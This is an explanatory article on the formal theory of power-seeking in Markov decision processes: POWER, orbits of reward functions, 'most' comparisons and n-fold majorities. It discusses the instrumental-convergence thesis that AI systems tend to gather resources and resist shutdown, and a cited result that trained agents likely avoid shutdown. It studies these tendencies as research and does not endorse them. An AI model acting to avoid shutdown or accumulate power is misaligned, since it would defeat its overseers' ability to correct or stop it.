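# Comparing the power of two states by counting over permutations of reward functions

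## The quantities being compared: states, optimal value and average optimal value

In research on decision-making agents, *power* often means the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and being locked in a cell takes power away because it hinders nearly all of them. If we know what an agent wants, we can work out which of two positions serves it better. When can we say that one position gives the agent more power than another without knowing what it wants?

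Averaging over possible goals gives each position a number that depends on which goals are included and how much weight each one gets. Alexander Turner and several co-authors developed a comparison that does not depend on any one such choice. It starts from any goal, expressed as a reward for each possible state of the world, and considers every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. One position ranks at least as high as another if, for every starting goal, it does better than the other in at least as many of these rearrangements as it does worse.

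The problem grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that a capable AI system would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of its final goal, since both are useful for most goals. This idea is usually called *instrumental convergence*. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued against it, saying that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this dispute in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* by fixing an environment and studying the best behaviour in it across many goals.

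Turner also described a narrower reason for the work on the podcast AXRP. He had earlier designed attainable utility preservation, a method that gives an agent a partial goal and subtracts a penalty for changes in its ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. In one experiment the agent could either shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty counted against the shove. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue random goals seemed to preserve its ability to pursue the right goal too, even though nobody had told it what the right goal was. In 2019 Turner had no formal explanation for this, and he wrote the paper on power to find one.

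### An environment with no goal attached

The setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. It also has a reward function R, which assigns each state s a number R(s) that the agent collects whenever it is in s. A *rewardless MDP* is an MDP without the reward function. It specifies how actions lead from one state to another but not which outcomes are good, so R can vary while the environment stays fixed.

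A *terminal state* is a state in which every action leads back to that same state, so the agent stays there forever and collects its reward at every step. Terminal states are a common way to model shutdown or the end of a game, and a reward function can make them attractive or unattractive like any other state.

Five states are enough for a working example. Call them A, B, x, y and z.

- From B, every action leads to x, which is terminal.
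- From A, one action leads to y and another leads to z, and both are terminal.

An agent at A can never reach x, and an agent at B can never reach y or z. A offers a choice between y and z while B offers no choice, so most people would probably say that A gives the agent more power. However, an agent that cares only about x gains nothing from this choice.

### Policies and visits

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is enough to consider policies that always choose the same action in a given state, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy of this kind. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so a reward ten steps away keeps less than 0.1% of its value at γ = 0.5, while a reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ close to 1 is called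 "farsighted".

Turner and colleagues look past the policies to the paths that they produce. Start in state s, follow a policy, and add up for each state s′ the discounted expected number of visits:

f(s′) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s′ at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The vector of these numbers, one for each state, is the *visit distribution* of that policy from s. Its entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) rather than 1, because the agent is in exactly one state at each time step.

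The only visit distribution from B has 1 on B, γ/(1 − γ) on x and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the entry on x is 9. From A there are two visit distributions, which for the same γ have 1 on A and 9 on either y or z. Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same visit distribution. The set of visit distributions from s therefore lists the distinct futures open to an agent at s, and its size is a crude first measure of how much choice the agent has.

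To find what a policy is worth under a reward function, multiply the visits to each state by that state's reward and add up the products. If r is the vector of rewards, this is the product f · r. The *optimal value* of s is the largest such product:

V∗(s, γ) = max f · r, taken over all visit distributions f from s.

In this form the environment and the goal enter separately. The rewardless MDP and the discount rate determine the set of visit distributions, while the goal determines r. Moving rewards around between states changes r and leaves the list of possible futures as it was. For the two states in the example the formula gives

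V∗(B, γ) = R(B) + γ/(1 − γ) · R(x)

V∗(A, γ) = R(A) + γ/(1 − γ) · max(R(y), R(z)).

### Averaging, and two corrections

Suppose we have a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single known reward function. The *average optimal value* of s is the expected value of V∗(s, γ) under that distribution. The order matters. We first find the best the agent can do for each reward function, and then we average the results. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that can get from any state to any other and occasionally receives a new task drawn from a known distribution, with plenty of idle time between tasks. The best state to wait in is the one with the highest average optimal value.

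State A shows how much the order of operations matters. Let the reward of each state be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that had to commit to y or z before seeing the rewards would expect 1/2 per step. An agent that sees both rewards first can take the larger. The probability that both draws lie below t is t², so the larger draw has density 2t, and its mean is the integral of 2t² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Choosing after seeing the rewards therefore raises the expected reward by 1/6 per step.

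The raw average has two features that make it awkward as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the starting state, although the agent is already there and can do nothing about it. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards the average optimal values of B and A are 5 and 6.5 at γ = 0.9, and 50 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99, although nothing about the environment has changed. *POWER*, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, corrects for both:

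POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward on the first step. The weights on all later steps, γ, γ², γ³, …, sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front is the reciprocal of that sum. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent collects from the next step onwards, on the same scale as the rewards. It has a finite limit as γ approaches 1. The rewards need to be bounded, or the expectation may not exist.

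In the five-state example, the discount rate does not affect POWER, because both A and B lead to a terminal state in one step. Under a single reward function, POWER is R(x) for B and max(R(y), R(z)) for A. Under independent uniform rewards, it is 1/2 for B and 2/3 for A.

Turner and colleagues prove bounds on POWER for independent, identically distributed rewards. POWER is lowest exactly when the agent has only one possible future, as at B, where it equals the mean reward of a single state. It is highest at a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and then stay there. This maximum is the expected value of the largest of n reward draws, where n is the number of states. For five states and uniform rewards the maximum is 5/6, which puts A's POWER exactly halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

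Delay lowers POWER. If a waiting state has A as its only successor, its POWER under uniform rewards is (1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3, or 0.65 at γ = 0.9. When a longer wait leads to a wider choice, POWER can be higher or lower. In one of the 2019 examples, one state leads through a forced step to three terminal states, and another leads directly to two. Under uniform rewards, the first state has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3. The ranking of states by POWER can therefore depend on the discount rate, even when the reward distribution is fixed.

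In the 2019 paper, every state had the same expected reward, so subtracting R(s) took the same constant off every state and could not change their order. When states differ in expected reward, the subtraction can change the order. For example, suppose the goal gives reward 1 to B and 0 to the other four states. The optimal value of B is then 1 and that of A is 0, but both have POWER 0. An agent at B collects one reward for being there and has nothing left to gain, so B's higher optimal value does not reflect more control over the future.

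### The ranking depends on the distribution

When rewards are independent and uniform, the average optimal value is 2/3 at A and 1/2 at B. Other reward distributions in the same environment give different results, which are easy to calculate from the two expressions above.

| Rewards | POWER of B | POWER of A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform on 0 to 1 in every state | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same, except that x is uniform on 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 | 2/3 |
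| Uniform on 0 to 1, with y and z always equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Certainly 1 on x and 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

A reward placed only on x reverses the ranking. That case is extreme, since it puts all the probability on one goal that strongly favors B, but a modest change is also enough. Raising the bottom of x's range from 0 to 0.4, with everything else unchanged, puts B ahead. If y and z always carry the same reward, choosing between them gains nothing, and A has no advantage. So the figure of 2/3 depends both on A having two exits and on the rewards at those exits varying independently.

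The uniform distribution has the greatest entropy of any distribution over rewards between 0 and 1, which makes it a natural way to express complete ignorance of the goal. This is an argument for treating it as special, but we are rarely completely ignorant of the goal. The people who design an AI system try to specify a goal they will be happy with, and real goals tend to treat whole classes of outcomes alike. A result proved only for independent uniform rewards may not hold for such goals.

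### From identically distributed rewards to orbits

The 2019 version of the theory assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states, though the distribution did not have to be uniform. Turner and colleagues wrote that without identical distribution "we could not prove much of interest", because a tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. They suspected that their conclusions would also hold for more plausible goals, but they had no theorem showing this.

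Turner's post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* at first included proof sketches for rewards that were not independent and identically distributed. He later removed them, explaining that the actual theorems looked different from what he had expected. The theory reached its new form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), which Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its main results depend on symmetries of the environment and concern what "most" reward functions favour.

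The 2021 version works around the problem of tailored distributions without excluding them. Turner and colleagues start with any bounded distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its probability on a single goal. They then consider its *orbit*, the set of all distinct distributions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. They compare the two states under each distribution in the orbit and count how often each state is ahead. Independent, identically distributed rewards are a special case in which the orbit has only one member, because permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. The 2021 version also allows chance in the environment, whereas the 2019 paper covered only deterministic environments, where each action has one certain result. Some of the new theorems hold at every discount rate, whereas the earlier results on power-seeking covered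 only the limits near 0 and 1.

In the five-state example, B is ahead of A under the goal that gives reward 1 to x and 0 to everything else. But A is ahead under two other goals in the same orbit, one that gives the 1 to y and one that gives it to z.

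## Stating the comparison: orbits and what "most" counts

That orbit has five goals, one for each state that could hold the 1. The remaining two goals put the 1 on A or on B, where it adds nothing to the POWER of either state, so the two states tie. The tally is therefore two wins for A, one for B and two ties. To turn it into a general comparison, we need a rule for which rearrangements to list and a rule for ties.

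### Orbits of goals and of distributions

A permutation φ of the states sends each state to a state, and never sends two states to the same one. Applying φ to a reward function R carries each state's reward along with it, so that the reward R gave to s now belongs to φ(s). In symbols,

(φ · R)(φ(s)) = R(s) for every state s.

Suppose R gives 3 to x, 2 to y and 1 to z, and φ sends x to y, y to z and z back to x. Then φ · R gives 3 to y, 2 to z and 1 to x. Under R, the POWER of B is 3 and that of A is 2. Under φ · R, the POWER of B is 1 and that of A is 3.

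The orbit of R is the set of all distinct reward functions that permutations can produce from it. Five states have 5! = 120 permutations, and the orbit uses all of them, including those that move rewards to or from A and B. If all five rewards differ, the orbit has 120 members. Equal rewards make it smaller, because swapping them changes nothing. For instance, with reward 1 on two states and 0 on three, the orbit has 120/(2! · 3!) = 10 members, and each member comes from 12 of the permutations. Counting permutations instead of distinct members would therefore multiply every tally by the same factor and leave the comparison unchanged.

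Permutations also act on distributions over reward functions. If a reward function is drawn from a distribution D and φ is applied to it, the result has distribution φ · D. φ moves the ranges and correlations along with the rewards. If one state's reward is uniform on 0.4 to 1 and the other four are uniform on 0 to 1, all independent, the orbit has five members, one for each state that could have the 0.4 to 1 range. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* illustrates the idea with a bell-shaped distribution over the rewards of two states. Two states have only two permutations, one that changes nothing and one that swaps them, so the orbit consists of the original distribution and its mirror image.

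A known reward function is also a distribution, one that puts probability 1 on a single goal. Mathematicians call such a distribution *degenerate*. Its average optimal value is the optimal value under that goal, and permuting it gives the degenerate distribution on the permuted goal. The distribution's orbit therefore matches the reward function's orbit member for member, so the results Turner and colleagues state for distributions also apply when the goal is known exactly.

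### The definition, symbol by symbol

Definition 6.5 of the 2021 paper compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂, each of which assigns a number to every distribution over reward functions. For the five-state example, let f₁ be the POWER of A and f₂ the POWER of B, both at the same fixed discount rate. Then

f₁(D) ≥most f₂(D)

means that for every distribution D in a chosen class 𝔇,

|{D′ in S · D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in S · D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|.

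S is the set of all permutations of the states, so S · D is the orbit of D. The vertical bars give the size of a set, so the left side is the number of orbit members D′ under which A has strictly more POWER, and the right side is the number under which A has strictly less. Members under which the two states have equal POWER are counted on neither side. For POWER, 𝔇 is the class of all bounded distributions, because POWER needs bounded rewards.

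The notation f₁(D) ≥most f₂(D) compares the two quantities across the whole class of distributions, although only one D appears in it. It can hold even when f₁(D) is smaller than f₂(D) for the particular D that interests us. In the five-state example, A ranks at least as high as B by this comparison, but B has more POWER when all the reward is on x.

The inequality has to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit in which B is ahead more often than A would refute it, even if A were far ahead in all the others. Within an orbit, B may be ahead in many members as long as A is ahead in at least as many. It does not matter which member we start from, since every member of an orbit generates the same orbit.

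Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which each member of an orbit votes for the state with strictly more POWER, or abstains if the two states have equal POWER. To satisfy the definition, A must win or tie the vote in every orbit.

### Counting the five-state example

When the goal is known, the POWER of B is R(x) and the POWER of A is the larger of R(y) and R(z). A has more POWER when y or z has a higher reward than x, and B has more when x has a higher reward than both. The tallies below, worked out by hand for this example, cover several kinds of goal.

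| Rewards on the five states | Goals in the orbit | A ahead | B ahead | Tied | A ahead or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five different values | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 on one state, 0 on four | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 1 on two states, 0 on three | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 80% |
| 1 on three states, 0 on two | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 on four states, 0 on one | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| The same value on all five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

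If the five values are all different, x has the highest reward of x, y and z in a third of the 120 arrangements, so B gets 40 of them.

With reward 1 on two states, B is ahead only if x has a 1 and both y and z have 0. The other 1 must then be on A or B, which gives two goals. A is ahead if x has 0 and at least one of y and z has a 1. Six goals put no 1 on x, and one of them puts both 1s on A and B, so A is ahead for five. A and B tie for the remaining three goals, which put the 1s on A and B, on x and y, or on x and z.

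When the reward function has a single 0, an agent at A can always reach a reward of 1. An agent at B does worse only if the 0 is on x, and it never does better.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count a smaller orbit by hand. They take a position in the video game Pac-Man where the three possible outcomes are death by a ghost, a cherry and an apple. Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. Death is best under two of them and a fruit is best under the other four. This 4-to-2 ratio equals the 80-to-40 ratio in the five-state example because both cases compare one outcome with a choice of two. In the five-state example, each of the six orders of the rewards on x, y and z appears 20 times.

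These tallies cover only a few of the infinitely many orbits. For known goals we can still cover all of them, because only the order of the rewards on x, y and z matters. We take any three rewards and assign them to these states in every distinct way.

- If all three differ, A is ahead in four arrangements and B in two.
- If the two lower ones are equal, A is ahead in two and B in one.
- If the two higher ones are equal, A is ahead in one, B in none, and two are tied.
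- If all three are equal, there is one arrangement and it is a tie.

A is ahead at least as often as B in each case. Every orbit of a known goal splits into groups of this kind, one for each way of fixing the rewards on A and B, so A is also ahead at least as often as B over the whole orbit. The same is true of distributions, because exchanging x and y turns every distribution under which B is ahead into one under which A is ahead, and never turns two of them into the same one.

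Three distributions from the earlier table of POWER values show how the count works when the goal is uncertain. When x has the better range, 0.4 to 1, B is ahead by 0.7 to 2/3. If y or z has that range instead, A is ahead by 0.76 to 0.5, and if A or B has it, A is ahead by 2/3 to 1/2. A is therefore ahead in four members of this orbit and B in one. When y and z always have equal rewards, A and B are tied. Any two of the five states could be the matched pair, so this orbit has ten members, and A is ahead by 2/3 to 1/2 in the other nine. When all five rewards are independent and uniform, the orbit has a single member, and A is ahead in it.

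### What a tie does to "most"

In everyday English, "most" suggests more than half, but the definition can hold when A is ahead in less than half of an orbit. With reward 1 on a single state, A is ahead in only 40% of the orbit. With a single 0 it is ahead in 20%, and with a constant reward it is never ahead. All three orbits satisfy the definition because B is ahead no more often than A. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which calls this theory the Orbital Markov Model, reasonably puts "most" in quotation marks when describing what the theory aims to show.

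The share of the orbit in which A is ahead can be made as small as we like by adding states that neither A nor B can reach. If we add 95 such states to the example and again put reward 1 on one state and 0 on the rest, the orbit has 100 members. A is ahead in two, B is ahead in one, and they tie in the other 97. A still has twice as many wins as B, but under nearly all of these reward functions the agent has no reason to prefer either position.

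If the two counts are equal, the definition holds in both directions. For example, the terminal states x and y have POWER R(x) and R(y). Swapping their rewards turns every orbit member in which x has more POWER into one in which y has more, and vice versa, so the two counts always match. Each state therefore ranks at least as high as the other, even though their POWER differs under any reward function that gives them different rewards. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) notes the extreme case of comparing a quantity with itself, where both counts are zero and the relation holds trivially.

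To claim that A has an advantage, we therefore have to show that the relation holds from A to B and fails from B to A. One orbit in which A is ahead more often than B is enough to show that it fails from B to A. In the five-state example, any of the first five rows of the table will do. This sense of "strictly more" is fairly weak, since it requires only that A is ahead at least as often as B in every orbit and more often in at least one.

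Lemma B.2 of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that if f₁ ≥most f₂, then f₁ is at least as large as f₂ in at least half of every orbit. If f₁ is larger in W members of an orbit, smaller in L and equal in T, the definition requires W ≥ L. W + T is therefore also at least L, so f₁ is larger or equal in at least half of the members. The last column of the table shows these shares, which range from 67% to 100%.

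The lemma does not work in reverse. Suppose A is ahead in one member of an orbit, behind in two and tied in two. A is then ahead or tied in three of the five members, but it loses the count by two to one. So the statement that at least half of every orbit favours A "at least weakly" is weaker than the definition requires.

### When the count settles a single case

The count usually doesn't determine which state has more POWER under the distribution we actually have. The exception, given by Lemma B.3, is a distribution that no permutation changes. Its orbit has only one member, so an inequality that holds for at least half of the orbit must hold for that member. If A ≥most B, then the POWER of A under that distribution is at least the POWER of B.

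Independent, identically distributed rewards are the standard example, so the 2021 theory recovers comparisons for the kind of distribution that the 2019 paper assumed. But the rewards don't have to be independent. Suppose one of the five states is chosen uniformly at random to have reward 1, and the others have reward 0. These rewards are strongly dependent, since a 1 on one state guarantees 0 everywhere else, but relabelling the states doesn't change their joint distribution. Under this distribution, A has POWER 2/5 and B has 1/5.

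*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers only this special case. It assumes that a random agent's utility function is drawn from a permutation-invariant distribution. If two options offer the same set of lotteries once we relabel the outcomes, such an agent is equally likely to choose either. Because the paper assumes a distribution over utility functions, conclusions of this kind are already about probabilities.

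### From a count to a share or a probability

"Most reward functions" refers to a share of each orbit, not a share of all possible reward functions. In the five-state example, an orbit has at most 120 members, while the possible reward functions fill a five-dimensional space. To define a share of that space, we would need a way to measure volume, and the share would depend on the region we measured.

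Let every reward range from 0 to 1. Goals with two equal rewards take up no volume, so A is ahead in exactly two thirds of the space. Now let the reward of x range from 0 to 10 and leave the others unchanged. B is ahead whenever R(x) is above 1, which covers nine tenths of the volume, and in a third of the remaining tenth, for a total of about 93%. The environment and the count within each orbit are the same in both cases.

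The count does constrain the volume if the measure treats all states alike. If we draw a reward function from any permutation-invariant distribution and then shuffle its rewards with a uniformly random permutation, the overall distribution stays the same, and every member of the function's orbit is equally likely. A is ahead or tied in at least half of each orbit, so the probability that A is ahead or tied is at least 1/2. Turner proves a similar bound for independent, identically distributed rewards, under an extra condition on the permutations that carry unfavourable goals to other goals. He conjectures a version without that condition. Here the count runs over single reward functions, so the shuffling argument does not need the condition.

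Designers don't choose an agent's goal by shuffling rewards at random, so real goals are unlikely to come from a distribution that treats all states alike. Turner and colleagues address this in a footnote to the definition. They write that by talking about votes and "most", "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure", which gives every member the same weight. They then allow that, in practice, some members of an orbit may be more likely to be goals than others.

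In the example of five goals that each put reward 1 on one state, suppose we have good reason to think the agent cares about x, so we give that goal probability 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. B is then ahead with probability 0.6, A with probability 0.2, and they are tied with probability 0.2. The count is still two to one in A's favour, but it is a poor guide to what we should expect.

The theory also covers uncertainty about the goal, because a belief about the goal is itself a distribution over reward functions. Counting over the orbit of our belief favors A even more. B has POWER 0.6 under the belief we hold and A has 0.2, but if we move the 0.6 to any other goal in the list, A has more POWER than B. A therefore has more POWER under four of the five beliefs in the orbit. But we don't hold those four beliefs, and counting over beliefs instead of goals still requires a reason to give every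 member of the orbit equal weight.

One way to turn the count into a probability is to state an assumption about the weights. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from those compatible with its training, meaning those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Using an orbit count, they conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, given several other assumptions about the rewards and the environment. The word "likely" depends on the uniform draw as well as the count, and Krakovna and Kramar list the uniform draw among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax.

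Their argument also changes which goals are counted. In Definition 6.5, the count always covers the full orbit. Turner and Tadepalli generalise it so that the count can be limited to members in a permitted set, and Krakovna and Kramar take the training-compatible goals as that set. They rearrange only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, because this cannot make its past behaviour less optimal.

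Restricting the list of goals can also reverse a comparison. If we permit only the goals that put reward 1 on x, on A or on B, then B is ahead for one of them and tied with A for the other two, so A no longer ranks at least as high as B. Which goals are possible can therefore matter as much as how likely they are.

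## Measuring how large the majority is

The basic relation guarantees only that at least as many goals favour A as favour B, so it doesn't distinguish an 80 to 40 majority for A from a 60 to 60 tie. One swap of states that turns every goal favouring B into a goal favouring A is enough to prove this. To show that at least twice as many goals favour A as favour B, we need two such swaps that never produce the same goal.

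Suppose B is ahead, so x has a higher reward than both y and z. If we swap the rewards of x and y, then y has the highest reward of the three and A is ahead. If we swap x and z instead, then z has the highest and A is also ahead. Each loss for A therefore gives two wins. Two losses cannot become the same win through the same swap, because repeating the swap would lead back to both of them. They cannot become the same win through different swaps either, because y and z would each need to have the strictly highest reward. So in every orbit, A has at least twice as many wins as losses.

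The argument also works when the goal is uncertain. If B has more POWER under some distribution, the mean of R(x) is higher than the mean of max(R(y), R(z)). Swapping x with either y or z gives A more POWER. The first swap gives y a higher mean reward than z, and the second gives z a higher mean reward than y, so again the two swaps never produce the same distribution.

The earlier tallies fit this bound. A wins by exactly two to one when the rewards are all different (80 to 40) or when a single state has reward 1 (2 to 1). When two states have reward 1, the count is 5 to 2. Swapping the two losses produces four of those five wins. The fifth has reward 1 on both y and z, which no swap of a loss can produce.

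Now let A lead to n terminal states while B still leads only to x. We can swap x with each of A's n terminals, so A has at least n wins for every loss. If the rewards all differ, each of the n + 1 terminals has the highest reward equally often, so the ratio is exactly n to 1. For example, when n = 3, there are six states and 720 arrangements, of which A wins 540 and B wins 180. If some rewards are equal, the ratio can be higher, because A also wins when several of its terminals share the top reward, but it cannot be lower.

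### From one swap to a million

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* used a single swap for each comparison and did not determine how large the majority is. In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment where one of their theorems holds for a million different swaps guarantees "more pronounced incentives" than an environment where it holds for only one. Turner and Tadepalli credit the 2021 paper with a more exact conjecture, that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, then going right should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left is.

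Turner announced an answer in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, about a week after he had raised the question in an earlier post. Turner and Tadepalli then published a general version. They write

f(A | θ) ≥ⁿmost f(B | θ)

when, for every θ in a permitted set Θ,

|{θ′ : f(A | θ′) > f(B | θ′)}| ≥ n · |{θ′ : f(A | θ′) < f(B | θ′)}|,

where θ′ runs over the members of θ's orbit that lie in Θ. Here θ can be a reward function, a distribution over reward functions or any other setting that we can permute. Setting n = 1 gives the 2021 definition. An n-fold majority implies that A is ahead or tied in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, which is two thirds for n = 2 and 99.8% for n = 500.

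To prove an n-fold majority, Turner and Tadepalli look for n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every setting that favours B into one that favours A.
- The new settings are still in the permitted set.
- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The proof is then a count. Each permutation maps the losses to equally many wins, and the n groups of wins do not overlap.

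The third condition is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule for choosing among three outcomes with utilities 1, 2 and 3. In the notation used here, an agent following it picks x when the utilities of x, y and z are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and otherwise picks y or z. Exchanging x with either y or z always turns a loss for A into a win, but each win comes from two different losses, so there are only three wins to three losses.

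In an environment, suitable permutations exist when one set of options contains copies of another. A set contains n copies of a smaller set if n swaps each map the smaller set into the larger one, and each swap leaves the copies made by the other swaps unchanged. A swap here may exchange several pairs of states at once. In the example, {y, z} contains two copies of {x}, because exchanging x with y does not affect z. Turner and Tadepalli prove that n copies give an n-fold majority for averages of the best attainable value, the kind of average POWER uses. They prove a similar result about which end states maximise long-run average reward. In a small environment from the 2021 paper, the agent can end up in a dead end or stay in one of three other states. The original theorem showed that avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the new theorem raises this bound to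 three quarters.

The 500-fold conjecture is therefore true when "500 times as many options" means 500 copies. If the larger set is not a whole multiple of the smaller one, the remainder does not count toward the bound. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner considers an agent that has 2 possible terminal states if it dies and 51 if it lives. The larger set contains 25 whole copies of the smaller one, so the theorem guarantees that living is optimal in at least 25/26 of each orbit, or 96.15%. He conjectures that the true bound is 51/53, or 96.23%.

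For a known goal, we can check this by counting. Suppose k of the 53 terminals share the highest reward. If k = 1, that terminal is in the larger set 51 times for every 2 times it is in the smaller one. If k = 2, both can be placed in the larger set in 1,275 ways and in the smaller set in only one. If k is 3 or more, the top terminals cannot all fit in the smaller set. The ratio is therefore never below 51 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli still list the general version, which also covers distributions over goals, as a conjecture.

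### Decision rules that do not maximise

This counting also works for agents that don't choose the best option. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from B to A if a single permutation of its parameters turns every setting that makes B more likely to be chosen than A into one that makes A more likely than B. One such permutation gives an ordinary orbit majority, and n of them that meet the three conditions give an n-fold majority.

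Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example shows how little the decision rule matters. For each rule, the table gives the number of the six orders of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 that make the agent more likely to end with a fruit than to die. The counts for the maximising, minimising, Boltzmann and satisficing rules come from their paper, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Fruit more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
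|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | The outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimising | The outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | At random, with probability proportional to e raised to the utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Best of two | The better of two random draws, repeats allowed | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilising, top half | At random from the top half of outcomes by utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
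| Satisficing, threshold 3 | At random from outcomes with utility of at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random | Each outcome with probability 1/3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | Always death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that minimises utility avoids death as often as one that maximises it, because death is the worst of the three outcomes in only two of the six orders. The satisficing agent is never more likely to die than to survive, but in four orders death and one fruit both pass the threshold and it chooses between them at random. The two-thirds figure therefore describes five of these eight rules, but not satisficing. Satisficing still has a twofold majority, because the number of orders that favour death is zero, and doubling it leaves zero.

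The stubborn rule is the only one in the table that is not retargetable, because changing the utilities never changes the choice. The random rule also ignores utilities, but it is trivially retargetable because it never favours death. The parameters can be something other than utilities. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Exchanging 1 with each of the other five numbers gives a majority of five to one.

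Their general theorem covers every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, and the swaps leave the full menu of options unchanged, the rule has an n-fold majority over utility functions. For maximising, minimising, Boltzmann choice, best-of-k sampling and satisficing, they also prove an n-fold majority over distributions over utility functions. For quantilising, they prove the n-fold majority only for single utility functions, and only when the agent starts from a uniform distribution over the options. They conjecture that this result extends to other starting distributions in which no option in the larger set is less likely than any option in the smaller one.

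### A video-game case study

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory mathematically, without training any agents, to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects items. They start with the first move, where the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If each action has its own reward and the agent picks the action with the highest, there is a four-to-one majority for some action other than down.

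They prove the same ratio for a simple learner that tries actions for 100 rounds, then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. During those rounds, it usually repeats the best action so far but sometimes explores. The proof relies on the learner having almost certainly tried the best action, which has probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, where ε is the share of rounds spent exploring. This bound is 92% for ε = 0.1 but only 22% for ε = 0.01, so the proof needs a reasonable amount of exploration.

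The action that most permutations favour can depend on what we permute. Suppose the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder. If we permute rewards over actions, most permutations favour one of the four actions that kill it, but if we permute rewards over later outcomes, most favour going down, because staying alive makes more outcomes available.

The main question is whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final screen, any screen can have any reward, and an exhaustive search finds the screen with the highest reward. The game is deterministic, so the agent can choose its final screen exactly. Far more final screens require leaving the room than don't, because each new room, score and inventory multiplies the possibilities. If the ratio between the two counts, rounded down, is n, there is an n-fold majority for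 leaving. Turner and Tadepalli do not estimate n.

A more realistic reward adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets in the agent's final inventory. Only four numbers can then be permuted, so an orbit has at most 24 members. Inside the first room the agent can get a key or nothing, while outside it can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. When all the values are positive, swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives a threefold majority for leaving. Moving from arbitrary screen rewards to item values therefore reduces the guaranteed ratio from a potentially enormous one to three to one, for the same behaviour in the same game. This ratio is a minimum, and Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent exploring three more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key, which is always better than a key alone if both have positive value.

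For learning algorithms, the result depends on how well they explore. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never reaches the first key, so changing the item values cannot affect what it learns, and it is not retargetable out of the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which was designed for games with rare rewards, to be much more retargetable, and speculate that more capable training methods generally will be. They base this on how the algorithms work, not on measurements. In a 2023 note added to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner calls his earlier result on optimal policies correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what we intend. He argues that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal.

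### Size and ties

A large ratio can come with a small advantage. Rewards of 1.002, 1.001 and 1.000 on x, y and z give the same two-to-one count as rewards of 100, 1 and 0. With the first set, the choice between A and B never changes the reward by more than 0.002 per step, so an agent that had to give up 0.01 per step to reach A would prefer B under every goal in the orbit.

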